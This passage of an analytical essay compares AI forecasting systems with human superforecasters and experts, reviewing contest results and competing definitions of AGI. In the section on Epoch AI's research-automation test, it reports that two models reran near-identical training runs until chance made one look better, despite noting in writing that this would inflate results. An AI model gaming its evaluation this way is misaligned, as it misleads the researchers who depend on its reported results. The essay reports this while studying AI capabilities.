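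Compared individually, the human professionals still look better than the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Metaculus warns that individual rankings are noisier than the team result, because comparing more competitors gives luck more chances to misplace someone.

Combining bots also helps. The best bot in spring would have scored −4.51 against the human team on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots undoes the gain. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The AI team can therefore lose narrowly or clearly, depending on how the organisers pick its bots.

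The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes/no and multiple-choice questions but led by 3.47 points on the 21 numerical questions, which are too few to conclude much from.

### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, with the contest still running, a bot named laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

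With only fifty questions, luck affects the rankings a lot. Partway through the summer season, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots. One of Preseen's bots was in 40th place. The fall Cup won't settle the comparison soon either, since Metaculus (2026) lists it as running until January 1, 2027.

Some companies instead offer their self-reported profits as evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a company he identifies as Preseen. The founder claimed that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises.

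If the Kalshi claim is true, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Someone who bet everything on each toss of a fair coin would need to win 16 in a row to do as well, a chance of about 1 in 65,000. But people with losing bots rarely tell bloggers about them, so the cases we hear of aren't a fair sample.

Even real profits measure something different from the comparative definition, because a trader picks which questions to bet on. A bot could make money by scanning hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes, yet forecast no better than a good human on a question that someone else has chosen. Alexander gives speed as one reason for the profits. The founder told him that the AI couldn't repeat its success because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi.

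AI forecasters may nonetheless be strong in finance. Preseen's bot beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better than humans at finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the sharpest criticism of the July announcement. It objects mainly that the AI systems were compared with superforecasters from 2024 who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, and it cites research from Tetlock's earlier project in which teams consistently beat individuals. Its earlier critique adds that the 2024 participants faced many questions under severe time pressure. About eight of them answered each question, compared with at least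 16 in even a basic Good Judgment project.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but this objection is sound. ForecastBench measures how superforecasters performed under one set of conditions. The comparative definition leaves unclear whether "human experts" means individuals or well-run teams, and a system could beat individuals but lose to teams. FutureEval comes closer to a comparison with teams because it combines ten professionals' forecasts on current questions, but combining forecasts afterwards isn't the same as letting the forecasters argue.

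Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute had presented market questions as a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Two of its examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing" because forecasters can largely answer them from past statistics. It adds that developers now know exactly which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do.

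The institute had already conceded part of this in its announcement, where it listed the old human baseline as a caveat and promised updated dataset questions and quantile questions along with the new superforecaster round. A quantile question might ask for the price that a share has a 90% chance of staying below, which tests more of a distribution than a yes/no question does. Good Judgment expects another solo round to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer an open contest with teams, updates and questions from real decision makers.

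One of its arguments is already out of date. In July it cited Metaculus's finding that the professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which fairly describes most seasons up to mid-2025 but not 2026.

### Copying the market

The ForecastBench team found that GPT-4.5 copied market prices when given the current ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The July announcement doesn't discuss whether the leading systems do the same, an omission Good Judgment criticizes.

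Using the market price is fair, because prices are good evidence and a forecaster who ignored them would usually do worse. But if both an AI and the superforecasters use the price, a tie between them on market questions may only show that both stayed close to it. After accounting for the hundreds of entries tested, no ForecastBench entry has reliably beaten the prices it received. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Vaticinus Research found that superforecasters add information to the price. Both results can be true because superforecasters, like the doctor in the drug-trial example, can know something useful and still be less accurate than the price overall.

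The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. It had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, according to its own explanation. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters did better before the September 2025 decision, keeping their probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fluctuated below 90%. They were right, but one success is little evidence of whether 100% was a sensible probability.

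For the comparative definition, copying market prices matters most on questions that have no market. A system that repeats prices could beat every individual expert on the questions people trade, but fail on a question about a hospital or a village that no market covers. FutureEval is better protected against copying because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, although a bot may still find a price for a similar question elsewhere.

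### Is there room above the best humans?

Matching human forecasters doesn't mean AI will go far beyond them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

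Kapoor and Narayanan's argument relies on the distinction between loss from unavoidable uncertainty and loss from forecasting errors. Suppose the correct probability that a government wins an election is 60%, given the public evidence, and a superforecaster says 62%. The expected Brier score is 0.24 from unavoidable uncertainty plus 0.0004 from the error. A perfect forecaster with the same evidence would improve the expected score by only 0.0004. Chess programs could far surpass humans because even the best players make large mistakes, but Kapoor and Narayanan think few such mistakes remain in forecasting.

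The weak point is that the unavoidable part of the loss depends on what information the forecaster has. Suppose an AI finds local polls that the superforecaster missed, and these are equally likely to move the correct probability up to 80% or down to 40%. The unavoidable loss then falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.20, about 100 times the gain from correcting the 2-point error. De Neufville's examples suggest that AI can gain this way. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

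More reading can't remove all the uncertainty, though. If a war depends on a decision that a leader hasn't made yet, no public document contains the answer. How much better AI can forecast than people depends on how much useful evidence people currently leave unread, which nobody has measured well. We can't infer this from the index of about 69, because even a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would score well below 100.

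Alexander bases his case for large further gains on extending the trend. In July he put the best specialised systems at about 31 on Metaculus's scale of forecasting skill and the top professionals at 36, with bots improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots would match the professionals around the turn of the year and lead by about six points in July 2027. He also sees forecasting as a test for other skills, because if AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, it may do the same in persuasion or research.

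FutureEval's scores support the trend only loosely. The bots' scores fell between late 2024 and mid-2025, rose almost 19 points by spring 2026, and have hardly changed since. The evidence so far fits both views, because both allow AI to reach human level and they differ on what happens after that.

If AI took a clear and lasting lead over teams of trained humans forecasting the same geopolitical questions at the same time, that would refute Kapoor and Narayanan's view. A lead that grew with each generation of models would be even stronger evidence against it. If AI only stayed level with such teams while improving quickly at other tasks, their view would look right. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

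That timetable may be optimistic. If scores vary as much between questions as they did in spring 2026, it would take about 330 questions for a two-point lead to reach two standard errors. That is more than three seasons' worth, and only some of those questions concern geopolitics. "Meaningfully" also needs a numerical threshold, because otherwise a small lead could count. The human baseline keeps changing too, since top forecasters already use AI for research. A fair test would need a rule, set in advance, on whether a language model counts as a simple automated tool.

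### What the questions leave out

Most of the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but the few that had resolved by spring 2026 were mostly short-term. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May.

There is little to check beyond that range. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and put the probability at 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. This close agreement suggests that the systems forecast much as humans do, but it isn't evidence that any of the estimates is right, since all three may have drawn on the same material and made the same mistake.

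Decision makers also often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

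Judging cause and effect is even harder. If the economy tends to do badly after one party wins, the party may have caused the slump, or an earlier slump may have led to its victory. The institute is studying this with a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. They can't rerun a real election, so they would find it hard to recognise even an excellent forecaster of such effects.

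Unprecedented events are hard for both humans and machines to predict. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". But human forecasters also learn from the past, and Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI had solved one by November. AI can therefore match the best human forecasters in a field where both are badly wrong, which would bring it no closer to meeting the absolute definition.

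According to Alexander, specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress. If that happens in other fields, a tie with superforecasters doesn't show that a system has matched the experts. FutureEval's questions cover 17 categories, including health, law, space and the natural sciences. But the 99 shared questions average about six per category, and the professionals don't have to be doctors, lawyers or physicists.

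## Definitions that require beating experts field by field

Testing a system against the comparative definition requires deciding who counts as an expert, where one field ends and the next begins, and whether the system must beat experts in every field. Several better-known definitions of AGI also compare machines with skilled people, but they differ on these questions.

### Where rival definitions set the bar

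Google DeepMind's scale, set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), ranks a system by percentile against adults who already have the skill being tested. A test of English writing, for example, counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the 50th percentile of these skilled adults, an "Expert AGI" as the 90th and an "Exceptional AGI" as the 99th. Superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms everyone. A system has to reach the required percentile on most cognitive tasks, and the tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed the best language models at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*,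 their 2025 update still placed the best models at that level.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI beats them at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at making scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat experts at practically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

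Testing the higher levels takes a lot of expert time. Comparing a possible one-month AGI with three experts on each of 50 tasks would take 150 months of expert work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a lower bar, requiring only the level of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper's website gives no scores for later models, so we can infer little from these figures about the systems of late 2026. Assigning probabilities to events is one of five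 topics within mathematics, so a system could reach 100% without forecasting an election or the result of a drug trial.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, demands about as much as the comparative definition does. "Full" AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, acquire new skills, and transfer them to new areas. Aguirre accepts that no human can do this, and that only a large group of top experts could, if they somehow became one mind.

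Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose abandoning generality in favor of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can also do useful things humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to a new task. For forecasting, that could mean counting how many past cases a system needs to see in an unfamiliar field before its probabilities beat the experts'.

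| Definition | Compared with | Breadth required | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative definition | Experts in each field | Every field | Probabilities |
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Performance |
| *t*-AGI | Most experts, given time *t* | Most cognitive tasks | Performance |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities, equally weighted | Test scores |
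| Full AGI | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Performance and learning |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Humans | Anything important | Ability to learn |

Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition has to be achievable, consistent and testable, and that most other definitions fail to meet these criteria. They call human-level definitions inconsistent because humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player but plays badly compared with a program that isn't very hard to write. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has enough of these to learn more than a tiny share of possible tasks.

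They also consider OpenAI's definition untestable, because evaluators would have to keep adding tasks forever. The same objection applies to the comparative definition unless someone fixes a list of fields. But Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also needs a list, since someone has to decide which tasks are important.

### The median expert, the best expert or a team

Suppose ten cardiologists each estimate how likely a patient is to survive the year, and each is typically off from the correct probability by 10 percentage points. A more gifted colleague is typically off by 5. If the ten make independent errors and none tends to estimate too high or too low, the average of their estimates is typically off by only about 3 points.

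| Forecaster | Typical error | Cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A typical cardiologist | 10 points | 0.0100 |
| AI system | 6 points | 0.0036 |
| The best cardiologist | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| Average of the ten | 3.2 points | 0.0010 |

This AI beats the typical cardiologist but loses to the best one and to the average of all ten. The last result depends on how similar the doctors' mistakes are. If half of each doctor's squared error comes from a shared source, such as an outdated textbook, their average is off by about 7 points and the AI beats it.

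The comparative definition leaves this choice open. Percentiles can describe the typical expert or the best one, but not a team. Ngo covers teams by adding a second number, so that a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

Ngo doubts that the exact level of expertise matters much, as long as AI is compared with experts and not laypeople. That may hold where AI improves quickly from useless to superhuman, as it did in chess. But in forecasting, the AI team in Metaculus's contests has stayed about level with the professionals since spring 2026, so whether AI passes the test can depend on which experts it is compared with.

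Todd compares AI with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. By the same reasoning, AI should be compared with whoever people would otherwise ask. A patient with a routine complaint usually sees one doctor, so beating the typical doctor is informative, but a government preparing for an epidemic convenes a panel, so AI should be compared with the panel. If evaluators use the best individual expert, they have to identify that person from earlier questions, because the top scorer on any one test was probably lucky as well as skilled.

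### A system that wins in 48 fields out of 50

Suppose a system predicts better than the experts in 48 of 50 fields, but worse in shipping insurance and rare childhood diseases. It doesn't meet the comparative definition. If we treat each field as one task, it does meet the "most tasks" requirement of Competent AGI and *t*-AGI, which takes only 26 fields. It might also count as full AGI, depending on how strictly we read "essentially all". Goldfeder and colleagues would want to know whether the two remaining fields are important and whether the system could learn them.

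Requiring a system to beat experts in every field makes sense if nobody knows where it is weak, because people who have seen it beat economists and meteorologists will also trust it about a sick child. If it is known to lose only in pediatrics and shipping insurance, parents can go to a specialist, and the two losses matter much less. It would then be odd to deny that the system is an AGI because of shipping insurance when it predicts better than the experts in physics, politics and most of medicine.

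Averaging scores over the fields can be harsher than counting wins. If the system's Brier score is better than the experts' by 0.005 in each of 48 of the 50 fields and worse by 0.15 in each of the other two, the system trails on average, because its losses total 0.30 and its gains total 0.24. A sensible compromise would allow a few losses but limit their size.

Chance also makes 48 wins hard to distinguish from 50. If the test in each field detects a real lead 95% of the time, a system that leads in all 50 fields will pass 47.5 tests on average. Passing 48 tests is therefore a typical result for a system that meets the comparative definition.

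### How finely to divide the fields

Tom goes out on about 40% of evenings. A system that knows only this gives a 40% chance every day, which is the correct probability given its evidence, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. Tom knows his own plans, so he gives 95% when he means to go out and 5% when he doesn't. These probabilities are also correct, because he has a 5% chance of changing his mind, and his expected score is 0.0475.

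If fields are divided too finely, no system can meet a definition of AGI that requires it to predict better than the experts in every field, however well it reasons. For example, if Tom's evenings count as a field, Tom is its leading expert and predicts them better than the system does. There are about eight billion such fields, and in most of them the person has information that no machine has.

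Giving both sides the same information would remove Tom's advantage, but the system would then only tie with him. If he tells it his plans, it can also assign a probability of 95% or 5%. In fields where the experts already make perfect use of the evidence, the definition would have to require predictions that are "at least as good" as theirs, not "better".

Even then, Tom may not be able to put into words how tempted he is to cancel. Unlike a meteorologist, he can also make his own forecast come true, so a fair test should leave out events that one of the forecasters controls. The problem mostly disappears in broader fields. If the field is "everyday behaviour" and the experts are psychologists forecasting strangers' evenings, neither side has private knowledge.

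Academic fields can also be very narrow. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists and sorted them into 11 themes. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and say that even a single theme may be too broad for one expert. Experts in a narrower field are better at it, so defining fields more narrowly makes the test harder for a machine.

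Dividing the questions into narrow fields also leaves fewer in each. Classical physics has five problems in this collection and particle physics has two. A system that can solve only 55% of problems like the five in classical physics would still get all five right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score proves little. A workable list would follow the specialties people train in and combine any that are too small to test.

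### Whether a bundle of narrow predictors counts

A system could send each question to the right one of a thousand or so specialised programs, such as a weather model or an election model. If every program beat the experts in its field, the system would meet the comparative definition as stated, although none of its parts would be general.

That result is acceptable for several good reasons. Morris and colleagues want AGI to be defined by what a system can do, not how it does it. The human side of the comparison is also a bundle, since "human experts in every field" means thousands of specialists who each know one subject. And Goldfeder and colleagues argue that with limited resources, specialised systems will usually outperform general ones, so a bundle may be the best predictor anyone can build.

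But many questions belong to more than one field. Suppose the weather model gives a 30% chance of drought and the election model gives a 40% chance that the government loses. The chance that both happen could be anything from 0% to 30%, and it is 12% only if the two events are independent. Neither model can supply the right figure, so somebody has to add another model or an expert who understands farmers' politics. With 1,000 fields there are 499,500 pairs, and the builders can't write a model for each.

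A fixed bundle would also be useless in a new field, such as the study of a new disease. This would disqualify it as Competent AGI or full AGI, because both require a system to learn new skills. The comparative definition can also exclude fixed bundles if evaluators include questions that cross fields and add new fields after the builders have finished.

### AI against experts in 2026

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that makes language models work together like a panel of physicians, beat human doctors at diagnosis by a wide margin. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary and has to request every other finding from a separate language model. Both can therefore obtain the same information, a condition that Tom's evenings did not meet.

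According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the comparison doesn't measure the system against a team of specialists.

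One reader objects to Todd that human ability depends so much on tools and time that any human benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, and the difference between 22% and 36% supports this objection. A mathematician is much better with a pencil than without one, and better still with software. The benchmark also varies from study to study. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a different comparison, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%, a much smaller lead.

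In physics, the score is even higher, but the comparison with experts is weaker. Each problem in *TheoPhysEval* has a previously unpublished numerical answer that is hard to guess. One problem is to find a property of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, when the closest published calculation covers five dimensions. One of that calculation's authors needed about a day to adapt the method. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 98% of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web access, it still solved 92%.

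Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They compare the models with an estimate of how long a world expert would need, not with physicists' scores on the same test. In Ngo's terms, the result is good evidence of one-day AGI for one kind of task. It also weakens the case for specialisation, because a general-purpose model handled problems from 11 themes, a range few physicists could cover. But these problems extend known techniques, and researchers must choose a good question before they have anything to calculate. Chandra and colleagues say AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

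AI did much worse when it had to come up with the idea itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but no internet access. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human-designed method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

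GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for how much the method slowed training and excluded gains due to chance. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one looked better by chance, although both had written in their notes that this would inflate the results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training, also fell short of its result.

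The human benchmark in this test is a published success, a much higher standard than the median researcher's work. Nobody knows how many human teams would have matched it with the same budget. The models did better on more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

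| Test | Human benchmark | Best AI result | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex medical cases | Individual physicians: 36% | 83% | Correct diagnosis |
| *TheoPhysEval* | A world expert's time: about a day | 98% | Correct number |
| Inventing a training method | One published method: 100% | 15% for models that hadn't seen it | Improvement in the trained model |
| Epoch's own work | Standards for staff | 65% | Quality of the work |
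| ForecastBench and FutureEval | Superforecasters and professionals | About level | Probabilities |

Only the forecasting contests graded probabilities. In the medical test, a correct diagnosis earned the same credit whether the system gave it a probability of 40% or 99%. Suppose a system is right in 83% of cases. If it always gives its answer a probability of 83%, its Brier score is 0.141, and if it always gives 99%, its score is a worse 0.167. Both versions would score 83% on the medical test, but only the first gives a surgeon an accurate estimate of the remaining doubt.

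Such a difference may well exist in practice. Earlier in 2026, Todd listed knowing how confident to be in a statement among the skills at which AI was still worse than almost all humans. The results of the best forecasting systems suggest careful engineering can overcome this weakness, at least for yes/no questions about the near future. To find out whether it does so in medicine, researchers would need to ask doctors and AI systems for probabilities on the same list of possible diseases.

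Correct answers are better evidence of correct probabilities in physics. The answer to a well-posed calculation, like a distant digit of pi, follows from what the solver already has, so the right probability is 0 or 1 for anyone who can finish the work. In AI research, a test of prediction would have models estimate the probability that each of several proposed methods will beat the baseline, with the estimates scored after the training runs. A model might do well on that test without being able to come up with a good method itself.

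### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

These results all depend on which tasks the testers included. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their collection partly reflects whom the organisers knew, and that quantum field theory supplies more hard calculations with checkable answers than other areas do. Majumdar thinks this dependence is unavoidable, and calls the claim "this system is an AGI" undefined, not false, unless the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a task distribution, a measure of performance and a limit on resources.

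A small change in the task distribution can determine whether a system counts as an AGI. Suppose an AGI must succeed on at least 98% of tasks, and a system succeeds on everything except knitting patterns. The system is an AGI if knitting makes up 2.0% of the test but not if it makes up 2.1%, even though the system itself is the same. Majumdar calls a group of tasks like this a "cliff set". In this example, the problem only affects systems near the threshold. With a pass mark of 90%, the system would fail only if knitting made up more than a tenth of the test.

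Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. "Expert-level" is somewhat more precise but has the same problem, as the cardiologists show.

The comparative definition depends less on the task distribution, because a system that beats experts in every field also beats them on average, however the fields are weighted. MAI-DxO led physicians by 47 percentage points on complex cases and by 33 on emergency cases, so it would lead by 33 to 47 points on any mixture of the two sets. But each set contains many diseases, and the system might do worse than physicians on some of them. Dividing the sets further would reveal this, as long as each group had enough cases to test.

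The absolute definition doesn't depend on the mix of questions, because a system that meets it gives every event its correct probability. But no machine can meet it. Majumdar sees the same dilemma in the idea of a universal problem solver. If the class of tasks is broad enough, no program can solve them all, and if someone narrows the class, whether a program qualifies depends entirely on which tasks they keep. This is a good reason to publish the list of fields and questions along with any claim of AGI. A claim that depends on such a list can still be meaningful, because "better than cardiologists on these 3,000 cases" can be true, and useful to a patient whose case resembles them.

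### Definitions that most people would fail

Every human fails the comparative definition. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions like this because people are the usual example of general intelligence, so a definition should include at least the average person. A machine that must do anything any human can do would need the abilities of Einstein and every other genius. People then hear that "human-level" AI is far away, when the machine is only far from a level that almost no human reaches. The post reserves "AGI" for lower levels and calls a system that matches the best humans "weak ASI", short for artificial superintelligence.

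One reader of the post replies that a good definition of AGI should exclude most people. The reader argues that most individuals can't do the important things humanity does, such as scientific discovery, and that for years authors used "AGI" for a machine that could do them and might be dangerous. Calling a weaker machine "AGI" would misapply those authors' warnings to it. The post's author answers that the best-known warnings concern superintelligence, which already has its own name.

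Both sides want people to take progress in AI seriously. The post warns that a high bar lets people forget how close powerful systems are. Todd worries about a low bar, because if experts announce that AGI is here and life goes on much as before, the public may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Neither offers evidence about how the public reacts.

The high bar makes practical sense for a predictive definition. Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's forecast of a drug trial wants to know if it is better than a specialist's, and comparing it with an average adult's guess wouldn't help. But the post is right that a machine can fail the comparative definition and still be highly intelligent, just as a highly intelligent person can know nothing about cardiology.

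Some researchers apply the lower bar and conclude that AGI has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that we recognise intelligence in other people only from their behaviour, often on weaker evidence than today's language models provide. They don't require a system to set its own goals, and compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. One of their standards is predictive, since they say that having a model of the world requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed" (quoted in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

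*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, objects that the commentary treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same, and that its question is a bigger problem than its argument. In comments on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner thinks they reject the need for agency too quickly, since a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes.

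Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their conclusion has little bearing on the comparative definition, because a system can do almost everything that one person can do and still predict worse than the specialists in many fields.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes an objection that applies to both. A table that listed a good reply to every possible question would pass any test of behaviour, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. A table of forecasts would need an entry for every possible body of evidence, and somebody would have to work out the probabilities in advance. No such table could fit in the universe, but that doesn't affect Maudlin's objection, which is about what the word "intelligent" means. If he is right, the comparative definition can serve as a standard for knowledge but not as a definition of intelligence.

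## Whether a system that only predicts can also act

As Chen's umbrella example showed, neither definition of AGI depends on what anyone does with a forecast. But turning predictions into actions often takes little extra work. If a system gives accurate probabilities for the outcomes of each possible action, a person or a short program can use them to find the best action.

### Planning with a predictor

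Suppose a shop can sell 300 umbrellas in a wet week and 100 in a dry one. It earns $5 for each umbrella it sells and loses $3 for each one left over. If the predictor gives a wet week a 70% chance, ordering 300 umbrellas brings an expected profit of $1,020 and ordering 100 brings $500. If the chance is only 20%, ordering 300 brings $220, so 100 is the better choice. The general rule is to pick the action *a* with the highest value of

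Σ *P*(*o* after *a*) × *V*(*o*)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, *P* comes from the predictor, and *V*(*o*) is the value that someone has placed on the outcome. The predictor doesn't need any goals of its own, because the shopkeeper supplies *V*.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines agents by combining a learned prediction function with a reward function. AIXI does the same with Solomonoff's probabilities. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps and discards any whose predicted results break a safety rule. The planner then picks the remaining action that does best on the goal, or makes no choice if none remain.

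*Schema* (2026) applies the idea to unfamiliar puzzle games. A language model writes a program that predicts how the game will respond to each move, then uses the program to search for a winning sequence without using up real moves. It carries out the plan one move at a time. If a prediction fails, for example because a key that should have stayed orange turns blue, the model stops and revises the program.

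### Twenty questions instead of a million plans

Testing every plan takes too long when plans have many steps. A driver who must turn left or right at each of 20 junctions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible routes. If we write 0 for left and 1 for right, each route is a string of 20 bits. Suppose at least one route reaches the destination. A good enough predictor can find it in 20 questions:

1. Ask, "Does a working plan begin with 0?" If the answer is yes, the first bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1, because some plan works.
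2. Keep that bit and ask whether a working plan begins with it followed by a 0.
3. Continue in the same way until all 20 bits are known.

Finding a 60-step plan takes 60 questions, while testing every 60-step plan at a thousand per second would take about 37 million years. If no plan is certain to work, the user can ask whether any plan that begins with the steps chosen so far has at least a 90% chance of success.

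This shortcut assumes that the predictor also answers questions about what could be done. "Will this driver arrive?" concerns one driver and one trip, whereas "Does a working plan begin with 0?" concerns 524,288 routes, nearly all of which nobody will ever drive. To answer the second question, the predictor has to do the search itself, or something equivalent. If it can only assess one complete plan at a time, the user has to test the plans one by one. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a method of this slower kind, which compares the first two actions, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

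Read literally, the absolute definition covers the powerful questions, since each has a true answer that someone could in principle check by trying the plans. The comparative definition requires much less. Human experts are poor at judging whether any of half a million plans would work, so a system could beat them and still be wrong too often for the search to succeed. If only one plan works and the predictor gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently, the search finds the plan only 36% of the time.

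### Seeing an action and choosing it

A predictor can give the right probability of an outcome for people who took an action and still mislead someone deciding whether to take it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to them.

| Patients | Took the drug | Survived | Didn't take it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
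| Mildly ill | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who took it survived less often overall because most of them were severely ill. A predictor that knows only whether a patient took the drug should give a 59% chance of survival to those who did and 80% to those who didn't. A planner that used these figures would ban the drug.

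The planner needs to know what would happen if the hospital set the treatment itself. If only severity influenced the doctors' choices, giving everyone the drug would save 50% of the severe half and 95% of the mild half, or 72.5% of all patients. If nobody received it, 65% would survive. Researchers write the probability of survival among patients whose doctors chose the drug as *P*(survival | drug), and the probability if the hospital gave everyone the drug as *P*(survival | do(drug)), where "do" means that someone imposes the action from outside.

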